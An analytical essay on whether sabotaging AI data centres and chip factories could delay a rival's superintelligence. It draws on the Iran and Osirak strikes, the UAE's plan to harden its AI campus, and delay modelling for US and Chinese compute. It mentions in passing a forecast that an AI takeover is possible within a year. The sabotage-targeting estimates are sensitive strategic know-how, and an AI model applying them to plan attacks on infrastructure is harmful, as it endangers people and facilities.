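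The early estimate also assumed that much of the equipment had survived. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that the agency believed some centrifuges were intact and the lower levels of Fordow still worked. But Grossi said in September 2025 that the attack had destroyed almost all the sensitive equipment at Fordow. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate for all three sites from David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security.

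Five months after the attack, the institute found no sign that Iran could enrich uranium in significant amounts. *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso) describes Fordow as nearly dormant, with soil blocking its entrances and a ventilation system that Iran would have to rebuild before using the plant again. "A few months" was too short if it meant the time until these plants were working again. But Iran had hardly tried to reopen Fordow, and a government has little reason to repair a plant that its enemy can bomb again, so the long closure may reflect Iran's choices as well as the damage.

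### What the bombing left behind

Iran still had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to IAEA estimates, which would be enough for nine or ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that most of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan, in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. Experts cited in the article concluded that the campaign had slowed the programme significantly but had not ended it.

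Iran's enriched uranium is comparable to an AI developer's saved weights. Both are compact, take large, expensive machines months to produce, and keep their value if the machines are lost. Weights are even safer than uranium because a developer can copy them.

The attack also left the attackers knowing much less about the programme. Iran's parliament passed a law restricting cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors have not entered any of the bombed sites since. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to see it the next day, but the war began first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

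An interim deal between Iran and the United States in June 2026 raised hopes that inspectors would return (ABC News, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, 2026). They hadn't returned by November, when Iran said that monitoring talks couldn't proceed while it faced military threats. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Iran's response suggests that carrying out the threat could end inspections that a state already allows.

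The war that began in February 2026 did little to settle the question. The United States and Israel hit Iranian nuclear facilities again, but they concentrated on places where Iran might turn enriched uranium into a weapon. The Jerusalem Post, citing Albright's institute, reports little new damage to the enrichment plants the two countries had wrecked in 2025.

Iran has kept building under Pickaxe Mountain, a granite peak near Natanz. Some analysts estimate that the tunnels there are 80 to 100 metres deep, though CSIS warns that this is a guess based on the amount of rock removed. Satellite images show more activity on the site's roads in 2026 than in any earlier year. Work continued at a high rate even while the interim deal was supposed to freeze the nuclear programme. *Israel Believes Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain* (Norman, Peled and Ward, 2026) reports that Israeli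 intelligence thinks Iran moved thousands of centrifuges there after the 2025 war. CSIS could neither confirm nor refute this, but doubted that the site was ready to enrich uranium.

The United States also has a limited stock of its largest bombs and is still replacing those it used in 2025. The CSIS analysts judge that bombing Iran every few months would be "insufficient and unsustainable" as a way to keep it from ever building a weapon. The 2025 attack delayed work at known plants but did not deny Iran the ability to build a weapon.

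### Osirak and the attacked state's reaction

An attack can also change how much the target wants what it was building. The classic case is Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981 because Israel feared it would produce plutonium for Iraqi bombs. Supporters of preventive strikes often cite the raid as a success.

In her 2011 article *Revisiting Osirak*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to examine that claim. She found that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb, without an organised programme to do so. After the raid, Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme with far more money and staff. It concentrated on enriching uranium, a slower and technically harder route than plutonium. Although the programme was badly run, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten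 years later. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

Defenders of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb a decade later. Braut-Hegghammer accepts that Israel forced Iraq onto a slower path, but argues that the attack increased the long-term danger by making Iraq more determined. The balance between these effects depends partly on what Iraq would have done without the raid, which nobody can know.

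A strike could cause a project to finish sooner. For example, a government has a five-year project and completes a fifth of it each year. An attack stops all work for a year, after which the government doubles its effort.

| When the attack comes | Finish without the attack | Finish after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| End of year 1 | End of year 5 | End of year 4 |
| End of year 3 | End of year 5 | End of year 5 |
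| End of year 4 | End of year 5 | Middle of year 6 |

The early attack backfires because the extra effort has more time to make up for the lost year. This complicates MAIM, whose critics at MIRI want rivals to act early, before an AI project becomes dangerous.

The Osirak pattern may be weaker in AI, however. Iraq had plenty of room to increase its effort in 1981, whereas a state that MAIM is meant to deter would already be racing. If it was buying every chip it could get, it could not easily double its effort. The risk is greater with a government that has left AI mostly to private companies. An attack on one of their data centres could persuade it to set up a military programme, with a large budget and much less openness to foreign scrutiny.

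Iran may be following a similar course. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) suggests that the case for building a nuclear weapon may be growing stronger inside the country. There is no public proof that Iran has decided to build one.

### The Emirates reconsider their AI campus

The United Arab Emirates has responded to the March 2026 drone strikes by looking for ways to protect its largest AI project, the UAE-US AI Campus. The campus is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts, nearly five times the power of today's largest AI site. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. The original plan put everything on a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi.

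Six people familiar with the matter described a different plan to Reuters (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 11 September 2026). Four of them said the project would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were also considering underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Air defences would include interceptors and electronic jamming. Other likely measures were blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

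G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" and that the project's details were under continuous review to meet security and resilience standards. This doesn't contradict the sources, who expected the first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster, to go ahead with some added protection, and most of the changes to affect the other 4 gigawatts.

News since then fits both accounts. In December, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that G42's data centre company, Khazna, had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, adds that the developer was about to deliver a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ajman, another emirate. The Ajman centre could equally be an early sign of dispersal or a separate project. The first 200 megawatts are only 4 per cent of the planned total,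 so we can infer little from their progress about whether redesigning the rest will cause delays.

Underground construction is becoming more common in the Emirates generally. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that some facilities at Dubai's new airport may also be underground.

### Why air defence needs strong buildings behind it

Air defence rarely stops everything. During the 12-day war of 2025, Israel, with American help, intercepted most of the missiles and drones that Iran launched, but Davenport notes that some missiles still got through. That level of protection may be too low for a building that one hit can close, even if it is good enough for a country.

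The interceptors work much better alongside the Emirates' other measures. In the table, the defence has an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each drone. An ordinary site closes after one hit, while a site strengthened with thicker walls and spare power and cooling closes after five.

| Drones in the attack | Chance that the ordinary site closes | Chance that the strengthened site closes |
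|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 60 | More than 99 per cent | 73 per cent |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why neither measure gives much protection alone and how a larger attack can overwhelm both. But the attacker has to spend more to close the strengthened site, and the defender can add interceptors too.

Dispersal makes air defence more expensive, because a country has to defend ten sites instead of one, or leave some exposed. The Emirates would probably have to choose which sites to defend most heavily, and those with military data seem likely to come first.

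### Heat and the limits of the comparison with Fordow

An enrichment plant is much easier to bury than an AI cluster. Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges. Even if each one used a kilowatt, including its share of ventilation and lighting, the plant would need only 3 megawatts. The largest AI site, in Indiana, has nearly 350 times as much power for its computing equipment alone.

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip turns into heat, which the operator has to remove continuously. One gigawatt is a billion joules a second, or 86.4 trillion joules a day. Evaporating a kilogram of warm water absorbs about 2.4 million joules. Removing a gigawatt of heat by evaporation alone would therefore take

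(86.4 × 10^12)/(2.4 × 10^6) = 36 million kilograms of water a day.

That is 36,000 tonnes of water a day, enough to fill about 14 Olympic swimming pools. The facility has to bring this water in and vent the vapour. A week's reserve would fill a basin 10 metres deep and nearly 160 metres on each side.

An operator could carry the heat to the surface in other ways.

| What carries out 1 gigawatt of heat | Flow needed | Size of the opening |
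|---|---|---|
| Air that warms by 20 °C and moves at 10 metres a second | About 41,000 cubic metres a second | About 4,100 square metres |
| Water that warms by 10 °C and moves at 3 metres a second | About 24 cubic metres a second | About 8 square metres, and as much again for the returning water |

Cooling the halls with outside air would require exhaust openings with a combined area of more than half a football pitch, plus openings for fresh air. This would largely defeat the purpose of putting the halls under a mountain. Water can carry the heat through much smaller pipes, so a buried cluster would almost certainly use it. But the water has to release its heat to the air, a river or the sea, and the equipment that does this can't all be deep underground.

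Electricity raises similar problems. A gigawatt from the grid has to arrive through transformers and power lines at the surface. The operator could put generators underground instead, but they would need air, fuel and a way to vent their exhaust. A gas power station that turned half its fuel's energy into electricity would add another gigawatt of heat.

### What burial protects and what stays outside

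Burial protects the chips and any weights stored beside them. The chips are the most expensive part of a data centre and the hardest for a country under sanctions to replace. Power and cooling equipment at the surface, fibre links to other sites and the homes of staff remain exposed.

An attacker could therefore halt a buried cluster without damaging its chips. Training would stop when the power or cooling did, and the developer would resume from a checkpoint after repairing the surface equipment. If repairs took six months, about as long as xAI took to install the first cooling plant at Colossus 2, the hypothetical 90-day run from the first section would finish 181 days late. If spare equipment in storage cut the wait to 30 days, the run would finish 31 days late. If the site lost a large transformer and had no substitute, the run could finish two years late.

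These delays can be as long as those at an ordinary site that loses its chips, but the developer has more control over them. It can keep spare chillers and transformers fairly cheaply, whereas keeping a second set of the newest AI chips idle would be very expensive.

Natanz gives some idea of how such a site looks after an attack, although the bombs there probably also reached the underground halls. Albright and colleagues found the main power supply and backup generators still in ruins nearly five months later. Iran had spread at least 19 cooling units around the grounds, apparently so that another attack couldn't destroy them all. Protecting scarce equipment this way can conflict with keeping a site running, since the units can't have been cooling anything while they were spread out.

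Strikes can also block the entrances to a buried facility. American missiles hit the tunnel entrances at Isfahan in June 2025. Vehicles seem to have been using one of them regularly again about a month later, but another was still full of soil in November. A blocked entrance wouldn't necessarily stop an AI cluster immediately, since engineers can run it remotely as long as its power, cooling and network connections work, but they couldn't replace broken parts. If each chip had one permanent fault a year on average, the cluster would lose about 8 per cent of its chips in a month without repairs.

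Burial does nothing against sabotage through software. The enrichment halls at Natanz were already underground when Stuxnet got in.

### Underground data centres that already exist

Companies have been putting data centres in old mines, bunkers and caves for years, mostly for security or cheap cooling. Pionen, in a former civil defence shelter in Stockholm, has about 1,100 square metres of floor space under some 30 metres of granite. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, built a data centre with more than 30,000 square metres of tunnels in the hills of Guizhou and has said it can hold 300,000 servers.

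The Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway is a closer comparison for an AI data centre. It occupies a former mine beside a fjord, is cooled with cold seawater, and has advertised an eventual capacity of at least 200 megawatts. That would equal the first two buildings of the Emirates' campus, or about a fifth of the largest AI site. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, but it doesn't seem impossible with a suitable mine and plenty of cold water. The Emirates have mountains in the north and northeast, but no cold fjords to supply cooling water.

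None of these sites has proven able to survive a serious attack. A mine that keeps out burglars and storms may still have power lines and pipes that a drone can reach.

### The cost of waiting for a tunnel

There is little public evidence on what it costs to harden an AI data centre. Reuters could not determine how the Emirates' changes would affect the project's budget or schedule. Delay may be a bigger obstacle than the price of construction. If burial doubled the cost of everything except the computing equipment, it would add about $7 billion at a site like Colossus 2. At the rents SpaceX is expected to charge, a one-year delay to a site of that size would cost $28 billion to $47 billion in lost income.

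The delay could be much longer than a year. Iran announced the start of work near Natanz in 2020, and in 2026 it was apparently still fitting out the tunnels under Pickaxe Mountain. Iran is under heavy sanctions and may have had reasons to go slowly, so a rich developer would probably be faster, especially in an existing mine. But even if construction took only three years, the largest site's computing power would grow about 35-fold in that time at the recent pace, and a hall designed for today's chips might be too small or lack the right cooling for the new ones.

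A long excavation also gives rivals time to respond. Analysts have watched Pickaxe Mountain by satellite for six years, and some of MAIM's defenders want states to threaten to sabotage any large underground data centre before it is finished. The United States did not strike Pickaxe Mountain in June 2025, when it was still under construction, but a year later President Trump was threatening to do so. Satellite images showed that Iran was digging but not what it planned to put there, and a government might hesitate to start a war over a site that is still empty.

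Developers could avoid much of this delay by burying only part of their capacity. Checkpoints and weights need almost no power and would fit in a small vault. In reinforcement learning, the chips that adjust the weights can be as little as a fifth of the total, as in INTELLECT-2. If a frontier developer could match that ratio, a 1-gigawatt run would need about 200 megawatts underground, roughly what Lefdal has advertised, and the other 800 could be spread over ordinary sites. Pretraining is harder to split this way, so a developer would have to finish that stage above ground or run it more slowly underground.

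## A simulation of strikes on American and Chinese computing capacity

The attacks in the Gulf and in Russia each hit only a few sites. To hold back a rival's whole AI industry, a state would have to destroy much of its rival's compute, which no state has tried. One researcher has simulated such attacks on the United States and China, in a project mentored by Delaney, who put the chance that the argument for MAIM holds at about one in four. In the simulation, large attacks delayed superintelligence by roughly one to five years but did not prevent it.

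### What goes into the simulation

In the simulation, the attacker wants to stop its rival from reaching a certain level of AI capability. The simulation measures that level in effective compute, which is the number of operations used in training, adjusted for software efficiency. If a new method produces an equally good model with half the operations, every chip's effective compute doubles. A country can therefore get closer to that level by adding chips or by improving its software.

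The targets come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. One is superintelligence, and an earlier one is the superhuman AI researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines the earlier target as roughly the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

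| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Growth of the world's AI compute | A forecast by Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project |
| Each country's share, and how its compute is spread over sites | Mainly Epoch AI's data on clusters and large data centres |
| Software progress | The AI Futures Project's model, in which more compute speeds up research |

China starts with about 14 per cent of the world's compute. The simulation lowers this share to 9 per cent by the date of the strike, on the assumption that China will find it harder to import, smuggle or rent advanced chips.

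The user then chooses what share of a country's compute an attack destroys. The delay is how much later the country reaches the target than it would have without the attack. The user can also shut down chip production, repeat the strikes, or give the surviving chips to a single company. In every case the defender keeps trying to build on schedule, and the government pays if private investors withdraw.

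### From one round of strikes to a permanent campaign

| Attack | What it destroys | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres only | 50 to 90 per cent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip factories only | Most production of advanced chips, for years | Nearly ten times the longest delay from data centres alone, but only if the attack comes early |
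| Medium | Both of the above | A longest delay not much greater, but the attack still works well nearer the target date |
| Maximal | Both, followed by 90 per cent of all new compute every month | Much longer delays than a single attack |

Even the minimal attack on data centres could involve a few dozen sites. The author conservatively estimates that a campaign that also targeted chip production would involve several dozen, some with several buildings. That is fewer than the hundreds of targets RAND's researchers had in mind, but far more than anyone has attacked so far.

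The simulation's headline result is a delay of about one to five years, but no simulated attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three. Timing probably explains most of the difference. An attack several years ahead can prevent the rival from making chips, whereas a late one comes when the rival already has most of the chips it needs and its software is improving fastest. The lower end of the range assumes extensive attacks, and a single round of strikes on data centres could cause a delay of much less than a year.

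The same attack would also be much harder for China than for the United States, because China would have to destroy far more sites with forces less able to reach distant targets. The author considers a Chinese first strike of this kind almost infeasible and an American one enormously difficult.

### Why replacing lost chips takes so little time

A short calculation gives the main result without the simulation. Suppose a country's installed compute grows by a factor of *g* each year. A strike destroys a fraction *f* of it, but all the planned new chips still arrive on schedule. If the country had an amount *C* on the day of the strike, then *t* years later it has

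*C*(*g*^*t* − *f*).

Without the strike, it would have reached *C* × *g*^*T* after *T* years. Setting the two amounts equal and solving for the extra time gives

delay = ln(1 + *f*/*g*^*T*)/ln *g* years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If compute triples every year and a strike destroys 90 per cent of it, the country reaches the level due in one year about three months late. By then the chips it lost would have made up only 30 per cent of the total, and three months of growth are enough to replace them.

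If new supply also falls to a tenth of the planned amount, the country will always have a tenth of the computing capacity it would otherwise have had. The delay is therefore the time capacity takes to grow tenfold. If capacity triples each year, that is ln 10/ln 3 years, or about 25 months.

| When the target level was due | 90% of existing chips destroyed | 90% of new supply lost | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
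| On the day of the strike | 7 months | None | 25 months |
| Six months later | 5 months | 17 months | 25 months |
| One year later | 3 months | 21 months | 25 months |
| Two years later | 1 month | 24 months | 25 months |

As in the simulation, attacks on chip production work best early, attacks on existing chips work best late, and combining them makes the timing less important.

If chip deliveries continue on schedule, even destroying every chip in the country delays the country by no more than the time its compute takes to double, which is about seven and a half months when compute triples each year.

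The slower compute grows, the longer the delays. If a whole country's compute grew at the rate recorded for the largest AI site, *g* would be about 3.3. An attack on existing chips alone would then delay a target due in one year by a little over two months, and an attack on both would delay it by 23 months. But growth may slow, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected for training compute in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. If compute only doubled each year, the same two attacks would cause delays of about 6 and 40 months.

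The assumptions that deliveries continue and that a chip is replaced on the day the new one arrives, before anyone has housed, powered and connected it, both favour the defender.

### Chip factories and the length of the outage

Only a few factories in the world make the most advanced AI chips and package them with memory. The simulation's author thinks destroying them would probably remove more than 90 per cent of future compute for years, even if the companies that supply their machines and memory survived.

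But the 25-month figure assumes that production recovers fairly quickly. Planned output triples every year, so even a tenth of it would match the pre-attack level after 25 months. If production instead stayed at a tenth of its pre-attack level, a country that had also lost 90 per cent of its chips would need about 26 years to reach the target originally due in one year.

A more natural assumption is that production stops entirely, then resumes at its previous level and growth rate. The delay then equals the outage plus the few months needed to replace any chips the attacker destroyed. A two-year stop and the loss of 90 per cent of existing chips would delay the target by about 27 months. How long a state could delay its rival therefore depends mainly on how long it takes to restart advanced chip production, which is hard to estimate because there is little experience of it. Intact factories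 elsewhere might take over some of the work, and chips already in warehouses would reduce the shortage in the first months.

An attack on factories can't remove chips that developers already have, so it would do little against a project that could reach superintelligence with existing chips. The attacker would therefore have to act while the threat was still speculative. The author sees this as a serious practical problem, because the attack would work best at that stage, but a government would also be least likely to approve it then.

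Most of the leading chip factories are in Taiwan, so China is more likely to attack them than the American mainland. An article in Lawfare argues that Beijing could try to slow American AI if Chinese leaders concluded that the United States was close to a breakthrough and that their own approach was too slow. It adds that China has already become more aggressive towards sensitive American supply chains. Stopping production in Taiwan would also hurt China, because its developers use many chips made there, some of them smuggled. China would still have its own factories unless someone attacked those too, but they can't yet replace the supply it would lose.

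### Giving the surviving chips to one developer

A government can offset some of the damage by taking compute away from less important uses. In the simulation, it gives the leading AI company nine-tenths of the country's surviving compute and of any compute built later. The company stops serving customers and uses all of its compute for research and training. Reallocating compute this way nearly cancels the delay from a medium attack.

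The effect is so large because the leading company normally controls only part of the country's compute and uses some of that to serve customers. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a quarter of the national total. The simulation begins with 37 per cent of the company's compute going to customers, which would leave it about 16 per cent of the country's compute for research and training.

After an attack destroys 90 per cent of the country's chips, the company receives 9 per cent of the original total, so it loses only about two-fifths of its research compute. If new supply also falls by 90 per cent, the company is about six months behind its original path instead of 25. If supply continues as planned, it returns to its original path in about a month and then moves ahead of it.

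On these numbers, an attack has to destroy more than 82 per cent of the country's compute to leave the leading company with less for research than it started with. A weaker attack could speed up the project it was meant to stop. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could also speed it up if it frightened Washington into giving one company most of the country's chips.

This is probably too optimistic for the defender. Many of the chips would be in small sites with slow connections, and engineers would have to adapt their software to several kinds of hardware. Competing laboratories would lose the compute for their own research, some of which would have helped the leader. The economy would lose services that people depend on, as happened in Russia when Yandex's sites closed. A government might not be able to divert nine-tenths of the remaining compute.

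The benefit also depends on what the government would have done without an attack. If it was about to concentrate the country's compute anyway, the attack still destroys capacity that the project would have used, and the delay returns to about 25 months. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will build clusters of 100,000 chips or more so that at least one of its laboratories can come close to American ones. The more compute China has already concentrated in this way before an attack, the less it can redirect afterwards. The United States would have more to redirect because its compute is spread across many competing companies.

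### Software progress helps the defender, but it also needs chips

Better software reduces the number of chips that a given capability requires. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, cites Andrej Karpathy's estimate that training GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000. Training an equivalent model now costs about $73. OpenAI released GPT-2 roughly seven years ago, so the cost has fallen 2.5-fold each year on average, though cheaper chips account for some of the drop.

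If efficiency kept improving at that rate, a country left with a tenth of its chips and no replacements could train today's best model again after about two and a half years. *Against racing to AGI* argues more broadly that better efficiency and distributed computing will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for progress at the frontier. An attacker that destroyed only chips would then have to destroy a growing share of them to achieve the same effect.

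ControlAI expects companies that can't build data centres to spend the money and talent on better algorithms. That could speed up software progress after an attack, but researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI systems that do research need it to run. A company left with a tenth of its chips would have to cancel many experiments and shut down many of the AI systems doing its research.

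*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that takeoff, the fast progress expected once AI does most AI research, would take about six times as long with a tenth of the compute for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training. The 80 per cent interval is 3.5 to 8 times.

The table compares ways of measuring the delay to a target due one year after the strike, assuming compute triples each year. The third row assumes that software becomes three times as efficient every year regardless of the attack. The last row applies the sixfold estimate and assumes that smaller losses of compute slow research along the same curve.

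| What the country has to catch up on | 90% of existing chips destroyed | 90% of new supply lost as well |
|---|---|---|
| Installed chips | 3 months | 25 months |
| Total computation done since the strike | 4 months | 21 months |
| Chips and software combined, with software unaffected | 2 months | 13 months |
| AI research, slowed by the loss of compute | 7 months | 5 years |

Delays in the right-hand column range from about one year to five, depending on how much software progress relies on compute. The full interval in the last row gives a delay of two and a half to seven years. Most of that range exceeds the simulation's three-year limit for an attack in the final year, but the results are compatible if part of the takeoff is already over when the attack comes. At one-sixth of the normal speed, the delay is five times the work remaining, so a three-year delay means about seven months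 of work were left at normal speed.

The results in the left-hand column are better for a defender. Even when research depends heavily on chips, a single round of strikes on data centres delays it by about seven months, because new chips arrive soon enough to keep the slowdown short.

### How much an attacker has to destroy

The simulation calculates what happens if 90 per cent of a country's compute disappears, but not how likely an attacker is to destroy that much. The share destroyed matters a great deal when the attack also affects new supply.

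| Share of existing and new compute lost | Delay if compute would otherwise triple each year |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 8 months |
| 80 per cent | 18 months |
| 90 per cent | 25 months |
| 99 per cent | 50 months |

Increasing the share of compute destroyed from 90 to 99 per cent adds as much delay as destroying the first 90 per cent, but the last sites are likely to be the smallest and hardest to find. If an attacker targets 90 per cent of a country's existing and new compute and each strike has an 80 per cent chance of working, the attacker removes 72 per cent on average. This causes a delay of about 14 months, compared with 25 months if every strike works.

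Damage may also be less permanent than the simulation assumes. Yandex says its supercomputers survived attacks that closed the buildings around them. If half the chips a strike reaches are unusable only until engineers can move them, those chips should count as delayed by months rather than destroyed.

To cause longer delays, the attacker would have to keep striking. In the maximal attack, only about a tenth of the planned chips are made, and strikes destroy nine-tenths of those as they come into service, leaving one per cent of planned new compute. By the simple formula, this delays a target due in one year by just over four years. The real delay could be shorter because software progress can continue.

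An attacker could in principle do more by destroying 90 per cent of the country's chips every month, including those that had survived earlier strikes. The compute left after each round would then shrink to about a ninth of one month's deliveries. That would come close to denial for as long as the strikes continued, unless software progress made even that little compute sufficient. But keeping this up for years would require almost complete control of the rival's skies, which neither the United States nor China has over the other.

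*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists as an open research question whether repeated sabotage is viable. Iran's repeated strikes on Bahrain don't answer it, because a rival racing for superintelligence would move its chips, build new sites and strengthen its defences between attacks.

### What a delay would be worth at the end of 2026

The value of a few months depends on how close superintelligence is, and forecasts of its arrival have changed quickly. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, he and his co-authors all expected one in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

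Their main reason was an 11-week study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR found that Anthropic's scores on a set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. The 95 per cent interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report.

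METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the recent acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so it speeds up research by a factor of about 1.7. AI systems that do research run on the same chips that an attacker would destroy, so as they do more of the work, losing compute slows research more. This makes the last row of the earlier table more relevant than the first.

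A target in 2027 also changes which attacks would be useful. By the simple formula, destroying 90 per cent of existing chips in December 2026 would cause a delay of about three to six months, depending on when in 2027 the target was due. Destroying chip factories would delay a target due early in the year much less than one due at the end. A government that had relied on the August forecast might have thought it still had two years to cut off supply.

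An attacker might prefer to wait until an intelligence recursion begins, the red line that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested. Under the sixfold estimate, destroying 90 per cent of existing chips at the start of a four-month recursion would stretch the recursion to nearly nine months. That is useful for an emergency negotiation, but short for building an inspection system that both sides trust.

The delay could help a rival more if it was just behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14 months, even though the United States tightened its chip controls meanwhile. A three-month delay could be enough for China to catch up, whereas two years earlier it would have left most of the gap. Progress is also 1.9 times as fast as before, so three months now brings nearly as much improvement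 as six months used to.

The narrow gap is also a reason to doubt calculations based on compute alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says the United States has about ten times China's compute and estimates that this gives it a lead of one to two years. The delay formula gives a similar lead, about 23 months at the recent growth rate. But Chinese models appear to be only months behind. Chinese developers can learn from American models and published research, and they may concentrate their chips on fewer projects. A country that lost 90 per cent of its compute could do the same if a rival was still publishing useful work, but the leading country would have fewer ideas to borrow.

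The forecasts are uncertain. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. There are also many sceptics. Even the effective compute needed for the early milestones is hard to estimate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, write that they originally inferred it from how long a coding task AI can complete, although nobody knows what length would be enough to replace programmers. They have since added estimates based on how much AI speeds up engineers and on AI companies' revenue.

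This uncertainty is larger than the effect of many of the simulated strikes. The AI Futures Project's expected date for a superhuman AI researcher moved by about a year or more between August and November 2026. A single attack that destroyed 90 per cent of a country's data centres would probably delay that date by less.
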